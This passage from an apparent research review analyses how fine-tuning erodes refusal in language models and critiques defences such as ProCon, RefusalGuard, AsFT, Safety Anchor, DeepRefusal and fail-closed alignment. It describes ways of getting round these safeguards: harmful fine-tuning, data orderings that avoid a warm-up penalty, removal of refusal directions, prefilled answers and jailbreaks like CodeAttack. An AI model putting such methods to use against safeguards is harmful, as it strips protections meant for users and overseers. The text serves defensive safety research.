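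They conclude that refusal depends on a fragile route through the last MLPs. But the rise in measured sharpness could be a result of weaker refusal instead of its cause, because any drop in the model's confidence in refusing can raise it. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that word's logit is 0.01. If the probability falls to 0.9, the gradient is 0.1, and the squared gradient used in the Fisher matrix is 100 times as large.

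The same effect could explain why sharpness fell after the extra refusal training, since the prompts came from that training set. It also predicts a smaller rise for SciQ, where accuracy fell only from 91% to 77%. It doesn't explain why sharpness rose at the end of the network while falling in the middle, so the location of the changes is still informative.

Changing the training method gives more direct evidence. ASAM, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, lowered attack success after training on 100 examples in all six cases. Attack success fell from 72% to 19% in one Qwen model, but only from 86% to 78% in one Llama model. This supports the idea that sharpness plays some role, although ASAM also changes other things the model learns.

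### Refusal words and compliance words

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens to follow the two kinds of word through the layers. At each layer, they took the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t)$$

In the copy trained on 10,000 refusals, this margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin never became positive.

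This suggests that a refusal signal remains but compliance outweighs it. However, the analysis covers only harmful prompts. Refusal words might rise just as much on harmless ones, perhaps because "I" is a common first word in many answers, so the surviving signal may have little to do with harm. Weng and colleagues subtract the harmless-prompt average for this reason.

### What patching the last layer can show

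For a causal test, Guo and colleagues patched hidden states between the aligned and fine-tuned models at the position that predicts the answer's first token. They expressed the result as a share of the difference between the two models' final margins:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar m^{(\ell)} - \bar m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\bar m^{\text{aligned}} - \bar m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Here $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is the fine-tuned model's average final margin after a patch at layer $\ell$. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. Putting the fine-tuned model's last-layer state into the aligned model made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the last layer is the main cause of the change.

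The 96.9% doesn't support this conclusion. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come between the last layer and the model's word probabilities. If fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, a last-layer patch would restore exactly 100% of the margin, wherever the damage was. The reverse patch has the same problem.

To see which layers are informative, suppose a model has 32 layers whose effects on the margin add together.

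| Where the damage is | Restored at layer 10 | Restored at layer 20 | Restored at layer 31 | Restored at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly over all layers | 31% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| Layer 32 only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row, so only the earlier columns help locate the damage. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth and became dominant at the last layer. This supports their account, because it means the fine-tuned late layers often produced a compliant response from the aligned model's hidden state.

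But they patched only the last token. The later layers still attended to the other template tokens, whose hidden states came from the fine-tuned model. Leong and colleagues found that the last token gets most of its information about harm from those tokens. A patch at an early layer comes before much of that information arrives, so it could fail even if the late layers were undamaged. This timing can't easily explain why a patch just before the last layer has a weak effect, since the last token should already have most of the information by then.

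### Middle layers or last layers

Lee and colleagues found instead that, after harmful LoRA training, patches from the middle layers onwards were enough to restore refusal. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Guo and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 ordinary examples | 5 to 100 harmful examples |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA additions |
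| Hidden states replaced | One token | Every token of the prompt and answer |
| Outcome | Margin between first words | Refusals in full answers |

Replacing every token also repairs the template tokens from which the last token collects information, so a patch at a middle layer has a better chance of working. How effective a patch looks also depends on the outcome measure. Suppose the margin is 6 in the aligned model and −2 in the fine-tuned one. A patch that restores 30% of the difference brings the margin to 0.4, which makes a refusal word more likely than a compliance word. The patch would therefore look strong when measured by refusal rate, but weak when measured by the share of the margin it restores.

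The training method may also affect where the damage occurs. Full fine-tuning can change the late MLPs directly, and it did much more damage than LoRA in Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs. When Lee and colleagues kept training from changing the earlier layers, the damage moved to later ones. The location therefore depends on both which weights training can change and how the original model refuses.

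Cao and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning also caused changes linked to weakened refusal well before the last layer, so it doesn't always act mainly at the end of the network. Their LoRA runs trained only the attention weights, yet 66 of the 120 resulting models refused noticeably less. Benign training can therefore weaken refusal without changing any MLP weights, although the MLPs in these models may still contribute less to refusal because changes to attention alter their inputs.

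The most plausible account is that benign fine-tuning weakens the signal on its way through the template, and that full fine-tuning also makes the late layers favour compliance. How much each contributes is unclear. To test this directly, researchers could patch either the last token or every token at each layer of one model after benign full fine-tuning, and measure both the margin and the refusals in full answers.

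### What fast recovery proves

Guo and colleagues found that the damage was easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples returned attack success to 0% in both model families. It took fifty safety examples after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Making the Llama models start their answers with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", with no further training, cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000.

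They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the models must have kept their representations of harm. But a model could continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal just because most sentences that begin this way end in one. The test would also need harmless requests. If the model refused to explain how to make a bomb but gave a cake recipe despite the apology, that would show it distinguished between the two requests.

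The ten safety examples could also have taught the model to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on MMLU and two other tests of ordinary ability. Most scores barely changed, but scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 to 13 points in two of the eight models. These tests score the model's choice between fixed answers, so they can't show whether it has begun to refuse ordinary requests.

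If the recovered models do refuse only harmful requests, they must already have had usable information about harm, because ten examples are far too few to teach a model what counts as harmful from scratch. As with the probe results for attacked models, that information could date from pre-training. Researchers could test whether anything from safety training survived by giving the same ten examples to a comparable model that never had safety training. If that model learned to refuse as quickly and as selectively, fast recovery would not be evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept anything from its safety training.

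## Constraining the representations while fine-tuning

When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer supplies the data and the company runs the training. The company can therefore add a penalty to the training loss for changes to the model's representation of refusal, and the customer can't remove it. Unlike freezing layers, a penalty can cover the whole network, so the company doesn't have to guess which layers the training will damage.

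### The ProCon penalty

Du and colleagues designed ProCon, short for "projection constraint", to stop the refusal direction from drifting. It has three steps:

1. Compute the refusal direction $r^{(l)}$ at each layer $l$ of the aligned model, and scale it to length one.
2. Run every training example through the aligned model. At each layer, record the projection of each answer token's hidden state onto $r^{(l)}$.
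3. During training, compute the same projections in the current model and penalise any change.

With $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ as the original hidden state of answer token $j$ and $x_{j,t}^{(l)}$ as its state at training step $t$, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\, r^{(l)\top}x_{j,t}^{(l)} - r^{(l)\top}x_{j,0}^{(l)} \right|.$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the training answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a token's projection at some layer falls from 3.0 to 2.2, that token and layer add $0.8\alpha$ to the loss. Movement at right angles to $r^{(l)}$ adds no penalty, so the model can still learn by changing its activations in those directions.

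A light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training preserved what the models learned from the task, while a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) made them safer but worse at the task. Because the direction drifts fastest early in training, Du and colleagues tried applying the strong penalty only during a warm-up, before the usual ten epochs without a penalty. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen.

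The penalty applies only to the training answers, and ordinary training data contains no harmful requests, so the penalty can protect refusal only if its effect carries over to such requests. Du and colleagues therefore added 1,000 safety examples to the training data so that the penalty would cover hidden states on both sides of the refusal direction. This halved the warm-up the models needed. But safety examples can also teach refusal directly, so the fair comparison is with models trained on the same examples without the penalty.

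### How much ProCon helps

The table shows average attack success on the same six sets of harmful prompts as before. For the last column, Du and colleagues also added 100 harmful requests with compliant answers to the training data.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 7B, harmful data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
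| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% | – | – | 46.4% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| Light penalty, safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Strong early penalty, safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

ProCon improved safety with almost no loss of task accuracy. On ordinary data, Llama 2 solved 41.6% of the reasoning problems before training, 66.0% after ordinary training and 66.2% to 67.0% with the versions of ProCon in the table. Du and colleagues found that the warm-up added little to task performance. The models must therefore have learned most of the task after the penalty ended, without the damage that ordinary training does.

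Adding the penalty to the safety examples clearly helped Llama 2, lowering attack success from 35.3% to 12.9%. In Llama 3, the light penalty barely helped, and most of the improvement came once the safety examples were included. Du and colleagues don't report results for Llama 3 or Qwen2 with safety examples alone, so we don't know how much the penalty contributed to the final result for either model.

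SWAT, an earlier method from the same group, did nearly as well on Llama 3 without using the refusal direction. It begins by training mainly the parts of the network whose changes damage safety least. With the same safety examples, it reached 11.0% on Llama 3 and 24.8% on Llama 2.

When harmful data was added, the light penalty did not reduce harmful responses to plain requests. On AdvBench, the average harm score (from 1 to 5) was 3.58 with the penalty and 3.42 without it. Safety examples alone lowered the score to 1.68, and adding the strong early penalty lowered it only slightly further, to 1.58. The strong penalty helped much more against jailbreaks. On the SAP30 template, adding it to the safety examples lowered the score from 3.80 to 1.08.

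Du and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. The reasoning problems don't measure this, because a model could solve them all and still refuse a question about killing a computer process.

### Penalising edits inside the refusal subspace

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri protect several directions instead of one. Their method, RefusalGuard, builds on ReFT, whose edits to a frozen model's hidden states, at chosen layers and tokens, have this form:

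$$\tilde h = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Here $R$ has only a few rows, each giving a direction in the hidden state. If the rows are at right angles to each other and have length one, the edit replaces the state's coordinates along those directions, $Rh$, with learned values, $Wh + b$. The rest of the state stays the same.

RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of each edit that falls inside the aligned model's refusal subspace. With $B_0$ holding that subspace's directions, as before, the loss is

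$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert B_0B_0^{\top}(\tilde h - h)\big\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over the edited layers, each with its own $B_0$, and the average is over training examples and edited tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives plain ReFT.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained models on ten synthetic harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA and with Circuit Breaker and RepBend, two methods that change how a model represents harmful content. Each cell in the table gives Llama-3.1-8B's results on AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench.

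| Method | Attack success | Refusals | Answers given the top harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71%, 69%, 75% | 30%, 31%, 25% | 67%, 66%, 69% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23%, 22%, 27% | 77%, 79%, 73% | 34%, 33%, 36% |
| RepBend | 12%, 11%, 15% | 88%, 90%, 86% | 28%, 27%, 29% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9%, 2.0%, 1.8% | 99%, 98%, 98% | 21%, 33%, 23% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. With RefusalGuard, the model refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its answers got the highest or nearly the highest harm rating. Unless one of the measures is wrong, at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as both refusals and severely harmful. This could happen if an answer opens with an apology and then complies. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. RefusalGuard has by far the lowest attack success, but on DirectHarm4 more of its answers than of RepBend's got the top harm rating.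 The same is true for Gemma-2-9B.

RefusalGuard also had the lowest accuracy on every test of ordinary ability:

| Method | Llama: GSM8K, OpenOrca, ARC | Gemma: GSM8K, OpenOrca, ARC |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76%, 83%, 71% | 71%, 78%, 66% |
| Circuit Breaker | 73%, 80%, 68% | 68%, 76%, 64% |
| RepBend | 71%, 78%, 66% | 65%, 74%, 62% |
| RefusalGuard | 67%, 76%, 64% | 60%, 72%, 60% |

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe this loss as modest. The table doesn't include the original models, so we can't tell from it how much ability each method removed. Training on ten harmful examples wouldn't improve a model's maths, so the gap of nine or ten points on GSM8K probably reflects a loss under RefusalGuard rather than a gain under LoRA.

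RefusalGuard reduced task accuracy less in runs on ordinary data. After Llama was trained on medical questions, its accuracy on them was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard, while attack success was 33% to 38% with LoRA and 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Training on maths problems and on general instructions gave similar results.

Some of RefusalGuard's advantage over LoRA may come from ReFT rather than from the penalty. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested the penalty's effect better by varying its strength in Llama while keeping the kind of edit the same. Drift is the subspace score defined earlier.

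| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Drift | Attack success | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

Even a weak penalty helps considerably and has almost no downside. Attack success never falls below 7% in this experiment, so the rates of 1% to 2% in the main results must come from easier prompts or different settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

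### Constraints on the weights

A provider can also restrict changes to the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's, which they call the alignment direction $d$. They found that Llama 2 stayed safe when they moved its weights a long way along $d$, but became unsafe after a move about a thirteenth as long in a direction taken from harmful training. AsFT therefore penalises the part of the weight update $\Delta W$ that doesn't lie along $d$:

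$$C = d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert^2$$

In tests of AsFT, Llama 2 7B was trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. When the task was news classification, the model gave harmful answers 17.6% of the time after ordinary training and 4.0% with AsFT, and task accuracy was 84.3% in both cases. When the task was maths problems, AsFT reduced the share of harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, and accuracy was slightly higher. Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time after news training with AsFT, compared with 73.6% without it.

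AsFT works, but its explanation is less convincing. If $d$ is a single direction among millions, the penalty covers nearly every change the weights could make, so AsFT is close to a plain limit on how far they move. If $d$ is a square matrix of full rank, $C$ equals $I$ and the penalty disappears. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only movement along $d$, which didn't reduce harm. But that penalty leaves almost the whole update unconstrained, so the comparison doesn't show that $d$ is special.

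Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training of Llama 2 acts partly through the main alignment directions, which is also evidence against treating the alignment direction as safe.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) builds the constraint into the LoRA adapter instead of the loss. Before training, the provider runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model. For each adapted weight matrix, the provider finds the main directions $U$ of the matrix's outputs on this text. A fixed module then multiplies the adapter's output by $I - UU^{\top}$, which removes its component along those directions. Because the module is fixed, training can't weaken the constraint to improve task performance, as it could with a penalty in the loss.

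However, $U$ contains the directions in which the outputs are largest, which may not be the directions that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The module could block useful learning along directions that all requests share and fail to protect a smaller refusal signal.

### Guard models that lose their refusals

Many AI systems use a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the main model. Companies may fine-tune the guard on data from their own field, which can damage it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, with and without a penalty.

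They extracted 32 directions per layer from the original guard's hidden states on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts. During training, they penalised any movement of those prompts' hidden states along these directions. The penalty gives more weight to directions with larger activations, and it grows when the task and safety gradients point in opposite directions.

In the table, movement is the average distance the prompts' states moved within the protected directions. Class distance is the distance between the average harmful state and the average harmless state. Both are measured at the last layer.

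| Guard model | Refusals: original, tuned, with penalty | Movement: tuned, with penalty | Class distance: original, tuned, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85%, 0%, 75% | 48.6, 30.4 | 12.2, 0.0, 11.4 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 46.0, 38.0 | 12.3, 10.0, 11.3 |
| WildGuard | 35%, 5%, 20% | 17.2, 17.2 | 11.0, 7.9, 8.6 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialisation. They think a guard concentrates its knowledge of safety in a few directions, so training that disturbs those directions does more damage than it would in a general chat model. But the tuned model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer to any of the 20 test prompts, and its hidden states no longer differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The model seems to have stopped working altogether, so its collapse isn't good evidence about safety in particular.

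The refusal rates are also a poor measure of a guard. They come from a keyword search on 20 prompts, so each prompt accounts for five percentage points. LlamaGuard is built to label requests as safe or unsafe, not to refuse them, which probably explains why the original seemed to refuse only 5%. Hossain and colleagues don't report how accurately the guards labelled requests before and after training, which a company would need to know.

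WildGuard's results are more informative because they include a larger test, judged by LlamaGuard. Attack success rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary training but was 3.6% with the penalty. Yet the penalty hardly changed how far the hidden states moved (17.21 without it, 17.17 with it).

### Whether less drift causes the gain

The best evidence that reducing drift protects refusal comes from RefusalGuard, which tested different penalty strengths while keeping the kind of edit the same. Each increase in strength lowered both drift and attack success. ProCon also kept the refusal direction closer to its original orientation, and the version that kept it closest had the lowest attack success. Blocking the reversion direction, as in the work described earlier, had a similar effect.

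But a penalty on any part of the hidden state also slows training, and a model that learns less from harmful examples will comply with fewer harmful requests. RefusalGuard's lower scores on ordinary tasks make this explanation hard to dismiss. Neither Du and colleagues nor Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report a control with an equally strong penalty on a random direction or subspace of the same size. If that penalty protected refusal just as well, the benefit would not come from constraining the refusal direction in particular.

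This objection is weaker against ProCon's warm-up, because models trained with it learned the task as well as those trained without a penalty. Something about the early constraint must have changed how the later, unconstrained epochs affected refusal, though any gentle start might have the same effect.

The penalty sharply reduced attack success for WildGuard, even though the states moved just as far as they did without it. This is a counterexample to the idea that safety depends on the amount of drift. The penalty did slightly increase the distance between harmful and harmless requests. Keeping the two classes apart may matter more than keeping either in place, which would also fit the weak relationship between total movement and safety in chat models.

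### When refusal can move elsewhere

Constraining one set of directions protects refusal only if training can't weaken refusal in another way. RefusalGuard penalises an edit only for what it changes directly at its own layer. An edit orthogonal to the refusal subspace at that layer can still alter the subspace a few layers later, because directions mix between layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

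Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use this kind of argument to justify constraining weights and activations together. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its input by $\Delta h$, then before the layer's nonlinear step its output changes by approximately

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0,$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input. Limiting only $\Delta W$ leaves the first term free, and limiting only $\Delta h$ leaves the second.

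The second half of the argument is stronger, because a penalty on activations covers only the prompts used to compute it, and the weights could still change the output for other harmful prompts. The first half applies mainly when the constraint covers only some layers, because a layer's input changes only when earlier weights change. A strict limit on every weight would therefore keep $\Delta h$ small too.

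In practice, a model can still learn to give harmful answers under a limit on how far its weights can move. *Safety Anchor* reports training a model on harmful data under a tight limit of this kind. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights stayed at about 0.9, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. AsFT may have the same weakness if it works mainly by limiting distance.

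The same paper argues that harmful training can also avoid any particular set of blocked directions. Its experiments restricted LoRA to rank one, with a random, frozen input vector $A$ and a trainable output vector $B$, and every attempt restored harmful behaviour. Because training could still change $B$, the direction the adapter writes to, the result shows that an attack can work with almost any input direction, but not that it can work without writing along the refusal direction. A constraint on outputs, such as SaLoRA's, might have stopped these attacks.

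*Safety Anchor* proposes constraining the final hidden state, since no later layer can undo a constraint there. Before training, the provider stores the aligned model's final-layer state at the last token of a few harmful prompts. During training, a penalty keeps the states for those prompts close to the stored ones. The experimenters used eight prompts and trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, 5.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 70.7% after ordinary training and 25.1% with the best alternative. Average task performance was unchanged. Storing a single prompt was enough to keep the share of harmful answers below 10%.

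Du and colleagues found that ProCon worked less well when they penalised only the last layer: attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 48.3% of the time, instead of 28.8%. This is compatible with the *Safety Anchor* result, because ProCon constrains one direction on the training answers, while *Safety Anchor* keeps the whole state fixed on harmful prompts. But the stored states determine only the first word of the answer, so training could still teach the model to begin with "I can't" and then comply.

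### Attackers who know the defence

In the service setting, an attacker controls only the training data but can choose it with the defence in mind. None of the main tests of ProCon, RefusalGuard or AsFT used data chosen this way. Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into more than 16,000 ordinary ones, and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used ten harmful examples. Yang and colleagues raised the harmful share to 60% and report that AsFT still worked. They also tried two jailbreaks on the finished model, but jailbreak prompts don't attack the training. Hossain and colleagues say their penalty still needs testing against deliberately harmful data.

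These experiments are therefore good evidence about accidental contamination, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from an attacker who chooses how much of the training data is harmful. One simple way to strengthen an attack is to train for more epochs. *Safety Anchor* reports that several earlier defences failed within ten epochs, with more than 30% of answers harmful, while its own lasted for 50. That is a tougher test, but the training data still wasn't designed to get around the constraint.

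*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defence more broadly, varying the attacker's training settings, loss function and order of data. In one schedule, the attacker trains on maths problems for 1,600 steps and then on harmful examples for 400, and in another the order is reversed. The first schedule would be a natural test for ProCon, whose strong penalty ends after the warm-up. A customer who controlled the order of the data could put ordinary examples first and save the harmful ones for the epochs without a penalty.

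## Strengthening the representations before release

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't add a penalty to someone else's training run, so any protection must already be in the model and survive data and training settings the developer never sees. Several methods change the model's representations before release to make refusal harder to remove. Most tests of these methods use jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights, so good results don't show whether refusal would survive fine-tuning.

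### Vaccine and Representation Noising

Two methods from 2024 introduced ideas that later work builds on. Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu designed Vaccine to prepare a model for drift by simulating it during safety training. At each step, they add a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ to the hidden states $h_l$ at every layer, choosing the perturbations that raise the loss most. They then train the weights $w$ to give safe answers anyway:

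$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w;\,h_1+\epsilon_1,\dots,h_L+\epsilon_L), \qquad \epsilon_l \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{h_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

The limit $\rho$ on the size of the perturbation is also the main weakness, because an attacker can train for longer and push the hidden states further than the simulation did.

Domenic Rosati and colleagues took a different approach with Representation Noising, or RepNoise. A model that refuses to write a harmful answer usually still has the knowledge to write it, so an attacker only needs to switch off the refusal. RepNoise tries to remove that knowledge by making the hidden states for harmful text look like random noise. In outline, the loss is

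$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \beta\, D\big(z_{\text{harm}},\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}.$$

The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The second measures how far the hidden states for harmful text, $z_{\text{harm}}$, are from Gaussian noise. The third makes harmful answers less likely. If this works, an attacker has to teach the model the harmful content again, which should take much more data.

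Later tests were less encouraging. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise could fail after changes to the attack as small as a new random seed. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a separate group from the one that developed Vaccine, remark that Vaccine may weaken under stronger training. They didn't test Vaccine itself, but they did test RepNoise, Booster (a later method from the Vaccine group) and Antibody (a newer method).

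The attack fine-tuned the last five layers of two models on about 100 harmful examples from each of three collections. Before the attack, the undefended models' attack success rate was at most 7%. The table gives the rates afterwards, with a dash where the model's text had badly degenerated.

| Defence | Qwen3-14B: JailbreakBench, HarmBench, BeaverTails | Llama-3.1-8B: JailbreakBench, HarmBench, BeaverTails |
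|---|---|---|
| None | 55%, 29%, 21.5% | 74%, 37%, 78% |
| Booster | 16%, 9%, 30% | 62%, 10%, 43.5% |
| RepNoise | 53%, –, 38% | 8%, –, – |
| Antibody | 4%, 19%, 13.5% | 0%, 13%, 7% |

RepNoise gave good protection in only one of the six cases, and the model's text degenerated in three. With Qwen on BeaverTails, Booster and RepNoise both did worse than no defence. Antibody did best in four cases. The group was comparing these methods with its own, so their developers might have got better results.

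### Refusing without the refusal direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, propose DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse while parts of its refusal signal are missing. They extract the refusal direction $\hat r$ from the original model once. During training, they remove it from randomly chosen layers $l$ and tokens $t$:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,\hat r\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

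Here $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A hidden state loses the direction only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time with the recommended $p = 0.5$. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse.

The training uses 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless requests that sound alarming. One pass with LoRA takes only about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

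Xie and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, prefilled answers (where the attacker writes the first words of the reply) and removal of the refusal direction, but explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks. The table shows how the removal probability affected Llama 3 8B. The second column gives attack success after removing the original model's refusal direction, and the third gives it after removing one extracted from the newly trained model.

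| Removal probability $p$ | Original direction removed | New direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

With $p = 0.3$, the model learned to refuse without its old direction, but it depended on a new one that an attacker could remove just as easily. Only higher probabilities protected against both removals, but they also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

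The same problem appeared in Llama 2 with $p = 0.5$. Removing the old direction had no effect, but removing the new one gave an attack success rate of 36.9%. Coalson and Hong (2026) later found almost the reverse in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, with rates of 1.0% for Llama 2 and 16.0% for Llama 3. The two groups used different test prompts, but a gap this large suggests the results are sensitive to how the experimenter finds the direction.

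DeepRefusal defended well against most prompt attacks. CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code, succeeded 87.1% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 0.2% against the trained model, but it still succeeded 73.5% of the time against the trained Mistral 7B. The two parts of the training protect against different attacks. When Llama 3 was trained without the harmful openings, prefilled answers succeeded 83.7% of the time, but removing the refusal direction still had no effect.

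### Building several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong try to prevent refusal from settling into one new direction. They call this fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that deny access when a part breaks. Their training runs in rounds:

1. Search by gradient descent for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and compute a set of perpendicular directions $Q_k$ that spans them all.
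3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every one of these directions removed, $h \leftarrow h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$, at all layers and tokens.

A second loss term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Each of the ten rounds uses 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, so training covers about 97,000 examples. Coalson and Hong updated all the weights in four of their five main models and used LoRA for the fifth.

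Averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and these five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against the fail-closed versions, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs hidden states much as Vaccine does, reached 2.1%, and the difference from 1.6% could be due to chance. But the fail-closed models answered more harmless requests, 88.5% compared with 77.6%. Two attacks still worked much more often against particular fail-closed models. FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request, succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, and prefilled answers succeeded more than 83% of the time against Llama 3 8B.

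Coalson and Hong tested whether the directions from different rounds still worked at the end of training by adding each one to the finished model's hidden states on harmless requests. They counted the directions that lowered the share of answered requests below a given level. They also counted the directions that were significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

| Model | Below 80% answered | Below 50% answered | Below 10% answered | More active on harmful requests |
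|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The models therefore have several directions that can cause refusal, but only two or three are strong. The last column overstates this redundancy because a statistically significant difference can be very small. In Llama 3, the directions from the last five rounds were barely active on any prompt. The results also cover only whether directions persist through the defence's own training, not whether they would survive later fine-tuning.

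Removing all ten directions from Llama 3 raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a version whose training removed only the latest direction in each round. This is good evidence that removing the earlier directions during training matters. But the 1% was measured under almost the same condition the model was trained to withstand. When Coalson and Hong found and removed a new direction in the finished Llama 3 model, attack success was 17%.

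In their test closest to changing the weights, they disabled neurons that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, this could raise attack success to at least 85% while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success first passed that level. This is encouraging, but fine-tuning is a stronger attack than disabling neurons because it adjusts many weights at once to restore compliance.

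### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues designed HARC to make the harmfulness and refusal directions active together, so that a jailbreak can't suppress just one. They found that models often represent harmfulness while writing a harmful answer, even if they didn't while reading the request. So they extracted a second pair of directions from the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

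For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding cosine for refusal at the template token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. A matching loss pushes both cosines to zero or below for harmless requests, and the same losses apply to the answer. HARC also trains the model on ordinary refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests. Chua and colleagues applied the coupling to between two and four late layers, where the two concepts are most distinct. They trained LoRA additions for 4,000 steps of 24 examples, or about 96,000 in total.

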